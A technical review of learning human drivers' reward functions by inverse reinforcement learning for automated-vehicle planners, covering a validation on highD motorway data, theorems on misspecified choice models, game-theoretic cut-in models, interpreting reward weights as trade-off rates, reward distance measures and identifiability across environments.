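Some planners for self-driving cars predict how nearby drivers would respond to each manoeuvre the car might make. In 2018, Sadigh and colleagues published one that predicts these responses using a reward fitted by IRL, and tested it with volunteers in a simple top-down driving simulation. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, rebuilt the planner's model of the human driver and tested that model on real traffic.

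They used the highD dataset, which was filmed by drones over German motorways without the drivers' knowledge. From 57 recordings they took all 5,581 cases in which a car made a single lane change to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers have to return to the right lane when it is free, and the reward has no term for that rule.

The reward has four features. One is the squared difference between the car's speed and its desired speed, which Siebinga and colleagues set to the highest speed the car reached in the recording. Two others depend on the distance from the lane centre and from the edge of the road. The last is for avoiding collisions, and apart from a constant factor it is

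$$\phi_{\text{collision}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_o)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_o)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right),$$

where $x-x_o$ and $y-y_o$ are the distances to the other car along and across the road, measured between the centres of the cars. The spread $\sigma_y$ is 1.4 metres, and $\sigma_x$ is at least 15 metres.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each lane change using the Laplace approximation. To keep the computation manageable, they cut every recording into pieces of five frames, or 0.2 seconds, and added up the log-likelihoods of the pieces. Fitting failed for 2,302 lane changes. For each of the other 3,279, they ran a simulated driver with the fitted reward from the recorded starting point for as long as the recording lasted. The simulated driver planned 0.2 seconds ahead and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding cars.

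| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share | Share of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

A run in which the simulated driver changed lanes and then crashed counts as a collision. Of all 5,581 lane changes, including those where the fit failed, only 24% led to a reward that reproduced the manoeuvre.

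Siebinga and colleagues then compared the lane changes on two standard measures. The time gap is the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. The time to collision is the same distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. At the moment of changing lane, the average time gap was 1.05 seconds for people and 0.85 for the simulated drivers. The average inverse time to collision was 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the simulated drivers, which corresponds to times to collision of about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds.

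These differences are statistically significant, but they amount to only 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations because individual lane changes vary so much. The collisions are much stronger evidence against the model. When staying in lane, people let the gap to the car ahead grow and shrink around a preferred value, whereas most simulated drivers kept closing in and then tailgated.

### Why this is not overfitting

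The simulated drivers failed in the same scenes their rewards were learned from. Overfitting would show up on new drives instead, so the fault lies in the model's assumptions, a problem called misspecification. Siebinga and colleagues accept that fitting each reward to a single lane change may explain part of the mismatch, but they expect more data to help only slightly because it would improve the weights without changing the features.

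People choose noisily and the planner always maximises reward, but this difference can't explain the result either. It might account for some of the 18.1% that stayed behind, since a person may change lane even when staying is slightly better. But 41.7% of the simulated drivers crashed or left the road, which no driver in these recordings did.

### Which assumption is at fault?

The 0.2-second planning horizon is an obvious possible cause of the simulated drivers' behaviour. They could accelerate sideways by at most 1.63 m/s², which moves a car about three centimetres in 0.2 seconds. Crossing a four-metre lane takes at least 3.1 seconds at that limit. The planner therefore doesn't account for the benefit of overtaking, and only moves over if the first few centimetres already improve its reward. It also can't predict most collisions early enough. Losing 10 m/s at the hardest braking in the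 dataset takes 1.5 seconds, so a crash that is 0.2 seconds away is often unavoidable. Siebinga and colleagues describe a driver who joins a slow, crowded left lane to get past a lorry further ahead. No reward weights can reproduce that choice if the reward for it comes after the horizon.

The desired speed probably caused most of the failed fits. In 97% of them, the fit first pushed strongly towards a positive weight on the speed feature, which would mean that the driver likes being away from the desired speed. None of 100 randomly chosen successful fits did this. A car that spends ten seconds behind a lorry and then accelerates has a high maximum speed, so for most of the recording its driver appears to be avoiding the speed they want. A positive weight makes the reward curve upwards instead of peaking near the recorded drive, and the Laplace approximation then fails because it requires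 the logarithm of a negative number.

Siebinga and colleagues point out that restricting the speed weight to negative values might have let these fits finish. But the restriction wouldn't make the highest recorded speed a better measure of what the driver wanted, and the fit might end with a weight close to zero.

The authors mainly blame the shape of the collision feature. Suppose a lorry is 40 metres ahead in the driver's lane, measured between centres, and the driver is closing in at 10 m/s. A car in the left lane is 20 metres behind, travelling at the driver's speed. With $\sigma_x$ at 15 metres, the feature totals about 0.04 if the driver stays in the lane and 0.41 after a move to the left. By this measure the lane change is over ten times as dangerous, although the car behind isn't getting any closer and the lorry is only about three seconds away.

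Real drivers move over anyway. The fit can only account for this by giving collisions a low weight, as if drivers didn't much mind being near other cars. The simulated driver still gains nothing by moving into the other car's zone, so it stays in its lane and, with so little weight on collisions, drives into the lorry. If an engineer had picked sensible weights, Siebinga and colleagues would expect the same flawed feature to cause badly timed lane changes. Fitting the weights made it cause collisions instead.

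This diagnosis is convincing for the cases Siebinga and colleagues describe, but it comes from watching a random selection of simulated drives. They didn't refit the model with a better collision feature or a longer horizon, so it is unknown how many of the 875 collisions each assumption caused.

### How far the result reaches

Siebinga and colleagues expect the same problem in other IRL models whose collision feature depends only on distance. They think changing the size or shape of the zone around each car wouldn't be enough, because people respond to time as well as distance, so they recommend a feature based on time to collision. They also suggest learning several reward functions, or letting the simulated driver choose with some randomness.

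This result applies only to the model tested, and a model with other features needs its own test. Huang and colleagues' highway model, for instance, compares five-second candidate trajectories, which avoids the very short horizon, and fixes the collision weight at −10, so it can't learn that collisions hardly matter. Average position errors don't show whether its simulated drivers would choose the right manoeuvres.

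### Checking the manoeuvre, then its execution

The procedure works for any learned driver that produces trajectories. It begins with choosing scenes. Siebinga and colleagues prefer recordings made without the drivers' knowledge, since people may drive differently when they know someone is watching. The scenes should include every instance of a manoeuvre, such as all lane changes to the left. Filtering them further, for example by minimum speed, would remove some of the variety the model must handle.

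The next step is to check whether the learned driver performs the right manoeuvre, which Siebinga and colleagues call tactical behaviour. The researcher lists every possible outcome, including those that never occur in the data, and writes simple rules that assign each simulated drive to exactly one. The researcher checks for collisions first, because a self-driving car would react most strongly to a predicted collision.

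Measuring the average distance between predicted and recorded paths can't replace running the learned driver. A two-metre difference may be harmless if the car is just a little further along an empty lane, or it may mean the predicted path runs through the side of another car.

The researcher waits until then to compare operational behaviour, which is how people and simulated drivers carry out the manoeuvre. Each manoeuvre needs its own measures, which research on human driving can supply. For lane changes, the time gap and time to collision when the car crosses the line are suitable. For car following, plotting how the two change together over time is more informative, because an average would hide the difference between a driver who stays near a preferred gap and one who keeps closing in.

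Siebinga and colleagues set no general limit on prediction error, because how much is tolerable depends on what the predictions are for. If a car predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane and that car moves over, it may accelerate into a gap that is about to close. If it predicts that people will leave margins as small as the simulated drivers did, it will drive too cautiously. An engineer could find the limit by giving a planner increasingly inaccurate predictions until it stops driving safely.

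If the model assumes noisy choices, it makes sense to run each scene many times and draw the simulated driver's choices from the fitted probabilities. A simulated driver that overtakes in 53% of runs may be a good match for a person who overtakes about half the time. If this version passes the check but one that always maximises reward fails, the reward may be fine. If both fail, the researcher can change one assumption at a time, such as the horizon, refit the reward and repeat the check.

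### What a wrong model of choice does to the reward

The test on German motorways covers one set of wrong assumptions. Skalse and Abate ask more generally which errors in the assumed model of decision-making leave the inferred reward usable. They assume unlimited data from a single decision-maker and allow any reward function over a finite set of states and actions.

A method that assumes a perfectly optimal driver tolerates no error in that assumption. The noisily rational model leads to the right optimal policy for any driver who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. It also ranks all other policies correctly if the driver really is noisily rational, even if the assumed noise level is wrong. The maximum entropy model likewise ranks policies correctly if its only error is the noise level.

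Suppose the driver in the three-option example picks the best option, changing lane, 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A noisily rational model that can give each option any reward correctly assigns the highest reward to changing lane. It also assigns equal rewards to staying and dropping back because the driver picks them equally often, although the driver's actual rewards for them are −1.40 and −1.68. A car using the inferred rewards makes the right choice as long as the left lane is free. When it isn't, those rewards give the car no reason to prefer staying to dropping back, although the driver would prefer to stay.

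Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. Recall the left-lane bonus that cancels out when the discount factor is 0.9. If the driver's actual factor is 0.95, moving into the left lane, staying one step and moving out again changes the total by

$$0.9 - 0.1\times 0.95 - 0.95^2 \approx -0.10.$$

A bonus a hundred times larger lowers it by about 10. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell any of these rewards apart, but at 0.95 some of them would keep the car out of the left lane altogether. A large enough bonus would do the same even if the assumed factor were much closer to the real one.

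Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies the same way. If the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, no method based on the usual models of choice can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is already very large. This casts doubt on a simplification in the motorway test. During fitting, the model lets drivers set their speed directly, while the simulated drivers could only control their acceleration. Siebinga and colleagues justify this by saying that they aim to learn the reward, not the dynamics of human control, but the inferred reward depends on the assumed dynamics.

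Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny change in behaviour can lead to a very different inferred reward. A driver who values changing lane 0.01 more than staying changes lane 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less does so 49.75% of the time, so their behaviour is nearly identical although their preferences are opposite. This result is less worrying than it sounds because the proof relies on drivers who are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding them.

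These are all worst-case results. With six features and a penalty on large weights, the fit may be unable to express a huge left-lane bonus, and a slightly wrong discount factor may then do little harm. The theorems mean this can't be assumed. Refitting with a few different discount factors and models of the car would show how much the weights and the resulting driving depend on these choices.

### Drivers who discount the future differently

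Many behavioural experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically instead of by a fixed factor per step, giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some constant $k$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what can be learned about such people from their demonstrations.

They give the example of someone buying a gym membership, and the same numbers can describe overtaking. Pulling out has a reward of −1, squeezing past a long lorry −16, the open road beyond it 30, and staying or falling back behind the lorry 0. With $k = 1$, a driver who is still behind the lorry values the whole manoeuvre at

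$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than staying. Once in the left lane, the driver values the rest of it at $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$ and would rather fall back. Such reversals can't happen with a fixed discount factor, and they can happen with any other kind of discounting.

The driver's next move depends on how they deal with the reversal. A resolute driver sticks to the original plan and overtakes. A naïve driver pulls out, changes their mind and falls back. A sophisticated driver foresees this change of mind and never pulls out. All three have the same reward function. A model with a fixed discount factor can't explain the naïve driver's behaviour as optimal under these rewards, since pulling out and falling back loses 1 in reward and gains nothing. The fitted model would have to treat the behaviour as a mistake or assign a positive reward to being in the left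 lane.

Even if an engineer knows exactly how the driver discounts, Skalse and Abate prove that for drives of limited length, unlimited demonstrations generally leave the reward too ambiguous to work out the best policy under a different way of discounting. The engineer would need that policy to make a car plan consistently on behalf of an inconsistent driver.

A short planning horizon is a special case, with a weight of 1 up to the horizon and 0 afterwards. A longer horizon therefore has to be used during fitting, because adding it afterwards isn't guaranteed to help, even if people really did plan only 0.2 seconds ahead.

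The paper contains no experiments and does not establish what happens when a researcher assumes the wrong discount function for such a driver. Whether people discount hyperbolically over the few seconds of a lane change is a separate empirical question.

### Drivers who anticipate each other

All of these theorems concern one decision-maker in an environment with fixed dynamics. In traffic, the value of moving into a tight gap depends on whether the driver behind chooses to make room. Game theory can model both drivers' choices at once. In a quantal response equilibrium, each driver is noisily rational and takes the other's choice probabilities into account.

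Suppose cutting in has a reward of 1 if the other driver yields and −5 if not, and staying has a reward of 0. If the other driver yields with probability $q$, the expected reward for cutting in is

$$E = q \times 1 + (1-q)\times(-5).$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is 0.4, and a noisily rational driver cuts in 60% of the time. With $q = 0.5$ it is −2, and the driver cuts in 12% of the time. A model in which the other car always holds its speed predicts less than 1% in both cases. Fitting that model to the driver who cuts in 60% of the time would give near-collisions a positive reward.

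Modelling anticipation also adds an unknown, which is how often the driver expects others to yield. A driver who expects others to yield 95% of the time and assigns −11 to the bad outcome has the same expected reward of 0.4. The researcher therefore needs data on how often others yield, and has to assume that the driver's expectations roughly match the data.

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) applies this approach to cut-ins in the highD data. It selects scenes in which a car spends at least a second next to a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in the adjacent lane, while its speed differs from that of the car behind the gap by 0.9 to 8.9 m/s. A scene counts as a cut-in if the driver completes a lane change within the next three seconds, and as staying otherwise. About 21.5% of the scenes are cut-ins.

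Song fits four models. The base model uses features of the current moment, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, and doesn't let the other driver respond strategically. The enhanced model adds more detailed features and lets the other driver choose between yielding and maintaining speed. The advanced model adds features of the last half second, and the hybrid model adds short simulations of what would happen next. For comparison, Song uses Wang and colleagues' 2022 game-theoretic model, whose reward is designed by hand from physical quantities. In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted, and F1 combines the two.

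| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Cut-in precision | Cut-in recall | Cut-in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% | 0.079 |
| Base | 15 | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% | 0.390 |
| Enhanced | 23 | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% | 0.330 |
| Advanced | 33 | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% | 0.450 |
| Hybrid | 36 | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% | 0.088 |

Always predicting that the driver will stay would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of the models. Song explains that the models are deliberately less accurate overall so that they catch more of the rare cut-ins, which is reasonable for a warning system. But the fit does this by counting cut-ins more heavily, which overstates their probability. Several weights in the base model equal exactly 2, the largest value the fit allows, so that limit determined them rather than the drivers' behaviour.

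The large advantage over Wang and colleagues' model is doubtful. If 21.5% of the test cases are cut-ins and a model finds 39% of them, its precision can't be below about 10%, even if it wrongly flags every case that isn't a cut-in. The reported precision of 4.4% is therefore impossible unless the test data had a very different share of cut-ins.

The results also don't show that anticipation helps. Song simplifies the models by giving cutting in the same reward $U$ whether or not the other driver yields. The expected reward is then

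$$E = q\,U + (1-q)\,U = U,$$

and the other driver's response drops out of the prediction. The enhanced model, the first with a strategic other driver, has a lower F1 than the base model, and any difference between them must come from the added features and the fitting. The improvement in recall from 24% to 49% comes with the features of the last half second.

One would measure what anticipation adds by fitting the same features twice and comparing the two fits on new scenes. The reward in the first fit would depend on whether the other driver yields, while the second fit would assume that the other car holds its speed. Song's models predict whether a driver cuts in, but not the path or safety margins of the manoeuvre, so they would need to be extended before they could go through the whole two-stage check.

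## Reading preferences off the learned reward

Even if a learned reward produces driving like the driver's own, a larger weight on comfort doesn't by itself justify concluding that the driver values comfort over speed. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) follows common practice when it fits weights by maximum entropy IRL and labels them efficiency, safety and comfort. Huang and colleagues call such rewards "highly interpretable" because they have explicit physical meanings.

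### From weights to trade-off rates

Suppose a fit returns the weights in the middle column below. The last column gives the same reward in other units.

| Feature | Weight | Same weight, other units |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost | −0.20 per second | −12 per minute |
| Hardest braking | −0.40 per m/s² | −3.9 per g |
| Gap to the car ahead | +0.05 per metre | +0.015 per foot |

Braking has the largest weight in the middle column and lost time has the largest in the last, so the two columns suggest opposite conclusions about comfort and speed, even though they describe identical behaviour. Suppose one option loses 5 seconds and requires braking at 1 m/s², while another loses 2 seconds and requires braking at 3 m/s², and the gap is the same for both. In either set of units, time and braking contribute −1.4 to the reward of the first option and −1.6 to that of the second, and the driver takes the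 gentler option 55% of the time.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation across the candidate trajectories removes the units, but the weights then depend on the road. If lost time typically varies by 1 second and braking by 1.5 m/s², the scaled weights are −0.2 and −0.6. For the same driver on a road with queues, where lost time varies by 10 seconds, the scaled weights are −2.0 and −0.6. Scaled weights show which feature influenced the driver's choices more on that road.

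A better summary is the trade-off rate, which is how much of one feature the driver would give up for a unit of another. With $\ell$ for lost time and $g$ for the gap, the reward stays the same if

$$\frac{d\ell}{dg} = -\frac{\partial R/\partial g}{\partial R/\partial \ell} = \frac{0.05}{0.20} = 0.25 \text{ seconds per metre}.$$

This driver would give up 2.5 seconds to widen the gap by ten metres, and 2 seconds to brake 1 m/s² less hard. Converting these rates to minutes and feet doesn't change the trade-offs they describe. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the rates either, so they don't depend on how consistently the driver chooses.

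We can check claims such as "this driver gives up two seconds to brake 1 m/s² less hard" or "this driver gives up more time for gentle braking than most people do". The second is probably what the sentence about comfort and speed was meant to convey. If a feature isn't linear, the trade-off rate holds only at a particular point. With Wu and colleagues' closeness feature $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is in metres, a little extra distance matters about 55 times as much at one metre as at five.

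### When to believe a rate

Near-duplicate features, such as acceleration and jerk, which both rise when someone drives abruptly, make individual weights unreliable. Suppose two scaled features have a correlation of 0.95 across the options and true weights of −0.5 each. With enough data to estimate either one alone with a standard error of 0.10, fitting both gives each weight a standard error of 0.32, although their sum is still −1.0 ± 0.10. One fit might return −0.8 and −0.2, and the next −0.3 and −0.7. A researcher could then conclude that one driver minds acceleration and another minds jerk when the drivers' preferences are identical. Dropping one feature or reporting their combined effect is safer.

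Comparisons between people also need a fixed overall scale, because larger weights may only mean that a driver is more consistent. *SocialTraj* (2025) avoids a free scale by describing each driver with a single angle, the social value orientation, which sets how much other people's interests count relative to the driver's own. This works only if the assumed noise level is right. The usual version multiplies the driver's own reward by the cosine of the angle. If the options differ only in that reward, a purely selfish driver who is half as consistent as the model assumes gets an angle of 60 degrees and looks considerate.

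A trade-off rate also needs its own error bar. Suppose the braking weight is −0.40 ± 0.08, the time weight is −0.20 ± 0.05, and their errors are independent. The relative errors of 20% and 25% combine to 32%, so the rate is 2.0 ± 0.64 seconds, which isn't clearly different from another driver's rate of 1.0 ± 0.4. If the time weight's error range includes zero, the rate has no upper limit. An interval computed by refitting the model to resampled trips shows this better than a standard error does.

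The rate should also be stable across refits that change the trips, the planning horizon, the candidate trajectories, the penalty on large weights or the list of features. If it is 2 seconds with five-second candidates and 0.3 seconds with three-second ones, it can't be attributed to the driver. Restarting the fitting algorithm doesn't test the stability of a linear reward, because that penalty leads every restart to the same answer.

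### Do people follow automated cars differently?

In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He use learned rewards to argue that people's preferences differ when they follow automated cars rather than human-driven ones. They used recordings by the self-driving company Waymo, taking 264 events in which a person followed an automated car and 1,376 in which a person followed a human-driven one, each at least 15 seconds long. They sorted the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups and left out those who fitted neither.

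Wen and colleagues use IQ-Learn, which trains a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ and then recovers the single-step reward by subtraction, as Bajgar and colleagues' method does. The state consists of the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead, and the difference in speed between the two cars. They plot the reward over two of these variables at a time, holding the third at its average. At 12 to 16 m/s, the highest rewards for non-aggressive drivers are at gaps of 22 to 28 metres behind automated cars and 14 to 20 metres behind human-driven ones.

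Two further results seem to support the claim. In simulations of drivers following automated cars, IQ-Learn reproduced the gaps with a normalised error of 0.204 for non-aggressive drivers and 0.212 for aggressive ones, compared with 0.254 and 0.227 for the next best method. These errors are somewhat optimistic because Wen and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the test events. They also fitted a standard car-following formula to each event. In both groups, drivers' desired headway (the time gap to the car ahead) and maximum acceleration differed significantly depending on whether the lead car was automated or human-driven. However, these tests concern the formula's parameters, and the paper reports no significance test on the rewards themselves. Of the ten tests, only the one on aggressive drivers' headway ($p = 0.003$) remains significant after a strict correction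 for multiple testing.

The way drivers were sorted raises a more serious doubt. The first two rows show the average headways that Wen and colleagues report, and the last row shows their average weighted by the number of drivers.

| Drivers | Behind automated cars | Behind human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 s (89 drivers) | 2.69 s (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive | 2.24 s (112 drivers) | 1.98 s (358 drivers) |
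| Both groups together | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

Within each group, headways are longer behind automated cars than behind human-driven cars, but the overall averages are almost the same. The researchers sorted the events behind automated cars separately from those behind human-driven cars, using features that include gap and headway. That put 56% of the drivers behind automated cars in the aggressive group, compared with 29% of those behind human-driven cars. If the dividing line falls at a longer headway in one set, both groups in that set will have longer average headways even if people drive the same way behind both kinds of car.

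The plots are also ambiguous. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward without changing which driving is best. Wen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.975 for non-aggressive drivers. When such a driver follows at a steady gap, $s'$ equals $s$ and shaping adds $-0.025\,\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi$ can be any function, the plots of equivalent rewards can peak at 15, 25 or 60 metres, with compensating rewards for opening and closing the gap. Wen and colleagues use the same algorithm for both kinds of lead car, which may produce comparable versions of the reward, but they don't check this.

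Even a real difference in following distance might not reflect a different preference. If automated cars brake differently, a driver with the same reward may need a different gap. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings are short and that other companies' control software might produce different behaviour.

A better test would sort all the drivers together, or compare the same people following human-driven and automated cars. One could also simulate a driver with the reward learned behind human-driven cars and measure how much worse it predicts gaps behind automated ones.

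### Looking inside a neural reward

Wen and colleagues' reward has only three inputs describing the situation, so plots can cover much of its range. A network with dozens of inputs has a different trade-off rate in every situation, and each plot holds most of the inputs fixed. Some planners produce a map of the cost of positions around the car, an approach that *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes as an interpretable interface between perception and action. Such a map shows which positions the planner ranks higher, but not whether the reason is smoothness, distance from another car, or something else.

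In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) measured how sensitive each network's reward output was to each part of the input, then tested their guesses with artificial inputs. They trained the networks on the true reward, which is an easier task than IRL. In one small grid world, the true reward was 1 for covering a goal square. The network had learned to output about 1 whenever no goal was visible, so it still output about 1 when the researchers removed the goal.

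The equivalent test for a driver's reward is to move the car in front ten metres closer and see how the reward changes. But a change in the reward may not change the driving. When Michaud and colleagues put two goals in the grid world, the network gave clearly wrong rewards, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, replace the reward with a simpler equivalent before plotting it. They search for the potential shaping that makes the reward as simple as possible, for example by minimising its average absolute value so that most rewards are near zero. In grid worlds, this returned deliberately obscured rewards to close to their original form, but rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy and hard to read. In a simple task where a car drives up a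 hill, the simplified learned rewards were clearer but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave take the remaining noise as a sign of real errors in the learned rewards, which makes the method useful for finding faults even when the simplified reward is hard to read.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A distance between rewards can replace the comparison of plots by eye. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose one called EPIC. It first converts both rewards to a standard form that cancels potential shaping, and then calculates

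$$D(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the converted rewards over a chosen sample of situations and actions. Equivalent rewards have distance 0 and exactly opposite ones have distance 1.

Adversarial IRL trains a reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's. In a simulated maze with a known reward, two reward networks trained this way were 0.57 and 0.78 away from the true reward. The learners trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward, but new learners trained on the finished networks scored only −27 and −31. Good imitation therefore isn't evidence that the learned reward describes the expert's goal.

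The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one also depends on the sample of behaviour used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was wrong only near one rarely visited spot. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the expert's own behaviour but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. With a wide sample, however, EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022).

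*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes differences that come from moving reward between the outcomes of an action. As with the distance in Skalse and Abate's theorems, a distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies the same way. In small random environments, one version had a correlation of 0.856 with the reward lost by optimising the wrong function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. On a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the method still ranked all the test rewards correctly.

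Nobody knows a driver's true reward, but distances between learned rewards can show how much a fit varies. With the data from Wen and colleagues' study, one could fit rewards to several random samples of people following human-driven cars and measure how far apart those rewards are. The reward learned from people following automated cars would count as different only if it were further from those rewards than they are from each other.

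### Trees and programs

Another approach is to learn the reward in a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree. A tree might assign −5 if the headway is below one second, −1 if the headway is longer but the car is well below the speed limit, and 0 otherwise. A person can follow each branch, and a tree can express thresholds that a single weight can't. But it has no useful trade-off rates, because the reward is constant within each branch and jumps between branches. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites several methods that learn rewards as trees and warns that readable forms can reduce performance.

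Rewards written as short programs are more flexible. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python from expert demonstrations. A search keeps the programs that best separate expert behaviour from other behaviour, and the language model revises them using the cases where they fail. The best program is then used to train a new policy, whose behaviour provides more counterexamples.

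On three of four simulated walking robots, policies trained on these programs roughly matched or beat two neural methods with 200 demonstrations. On the fourth, a humanoid, they scored 9% to 11% lower than the better neural method. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. The experts weren't human drivers, so the test doesn't show how the method would compare with the neural ones on recorded driving.

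Work on driving has mostly used language models to design rewards for a car. *AED* (2025) describes how systems such as Eureka write reward code and revise it based on training results. *DriveMind* (2025) compares fourteen methods, including two versions of Revolve, another such system. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a measure of how well a camera image matches written descriptions with terms for the car's own state. The descriptions are easy to read, but a neural network computes how well each one matches. These rewards may produce good driving, but they aren't estimates of what a particular driver wants.

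Code isn't necessarily readable either. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) criticises Eureka's rewards for lacking interpretability, and Sapora and colleagues base their claim of interpretability on people's ability to inspect the code. Tests with people are less common. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* cites two studies by Sanneman and Shah, from 2021 and 2022, which tested how well simple explanations of linear rewards work and how much mental effort they take. For a driver's reward, one could ask people to predict which of two new drives the driver would choose, and check whether seeing the reward helps them more than watching a few recordings.

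### A readable reward can still be wrong about motives

A learned reward may misdescribe the driver even if people understand its formula perfectly. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a reward that favours braking when the brake indicator on the dashboard is lit. This rule is easy to understand, and it fits the recordings because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes, but drivers don't brake because the light is on.

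The label on a feature can mislead in the same way. The weight of −0.40 on hard braking might come from a dislike of being jolted, a wish to save fuel or a child asleep in the back. All three could produce the same recordings and the same rate of two seconds per m/s². The researcher adds the word "comfort". A language model that writes "penalise discomfort" beside a line of code may also be drawing on what people generally say about driving.

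Recordings of situations where these motives would lead to different behaviour can help separate them. If the driver brakes just as gently when alone in the car and when someone else pays for the fuel, the sleeping child and the cost of fuel become less likely explanations. The driver may still dislike being jolted, or may brake gently out of habit.

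## Learning a reward that carries over to other roads and cars

Two motives can produce the same driving on one road but different driving on another. If the learned reward reflects the wrong motive, nobody may notice until a car uses that reward somewhere else.

### Three drivers and an empty lane

The cautious, indifferent and risk-seeking drivers from the earlier example all changed lane 53% of the time when the gap on the left was tight. Suppose that on another road the left lane is empty. Staying behind the slow car has a lost speed of 0.6 and a closeness risk of 0.2. Changing lane reduces lost speed to 0.1 and leaves closeness risk the same, so it is worth $-0.5\,w_1$ more than staying.

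| Driver | Weights (lost speed, closeness) | Changes lane, tight gap | Changes lane, empty lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (−2, −1) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Indifferent to risk | (−1.4, 0) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Risk-seeking | (0, 2.33) | 0.53 | 0.50 |

An engineer who recorded driving only on the first road could have learned any of these rewards. A car using the risk-seeker's reward would have no reason to leave a queue for an empty lane.

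The same disagreement makes it possible to tell the drivers apart. About 20 choices on the second road would usually separate the cautious driver from the risk-seeking one, and about 200 would separate the cautious driver from the indifferent one. The second road alone isn't enough, because choices there don't reveal the closeness weight, $w_2$. But they show that the cautious driver's $w_1$ is −2, and choices on the first road show that $w_1 - 0.6\,w_2$ is −1.4, so $w_2$ must be −1.

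On some new roads, it makes no difference which of the three drivers' rewards the engineer has. If the options there satisfy closeness risk $= 0.3 - 0.6 \times$ lost speed, all three drivers still make the same choices.

### One reward under two sets of dynamics

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when two environments are enough if the reward can be any table of values for states and actions. They assume a noisily rational driver with a known noise level, known dynamics and unlimited recordings. With $\beta = 1$, every reward that explains the driver in one environment has the form

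$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')],$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Any function $V$ will do, which is the same freedom as in potential shaping. If the driver has the same reward in a second environment, then for every state and action

$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(S')] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(S')].$$

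The unknowns are the values of $V_1$ and $V_2$ in each state. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. At best, these equations determine the reward except for an added constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a researcher can run before recording anyone. A matrix built from the two sets of dynamics must have rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. They tried the test on a grid world with 100 squares, which requires a rank of 199. The agent slipped to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The matrix had the required rank, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

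The left-lane bonus from the earlier discussion of shaping shows why a second environment helps. The bonus added 0.9 for moving left and subtracted the same amount later, so it didn't affect driving. Suppose a fit stores the 0.9 as a reward for the action of pulling left, and the driver then enters denser traffic, where half the attempts fail. A failed attempt still earns 0.9 but leads to no later loss. On average, the reward overvalues each attempt by at least 0.45, so a driver with this reward would keep trying to pull left. If the real driver doesn't, the recordings from denser traffic rule out this reward.

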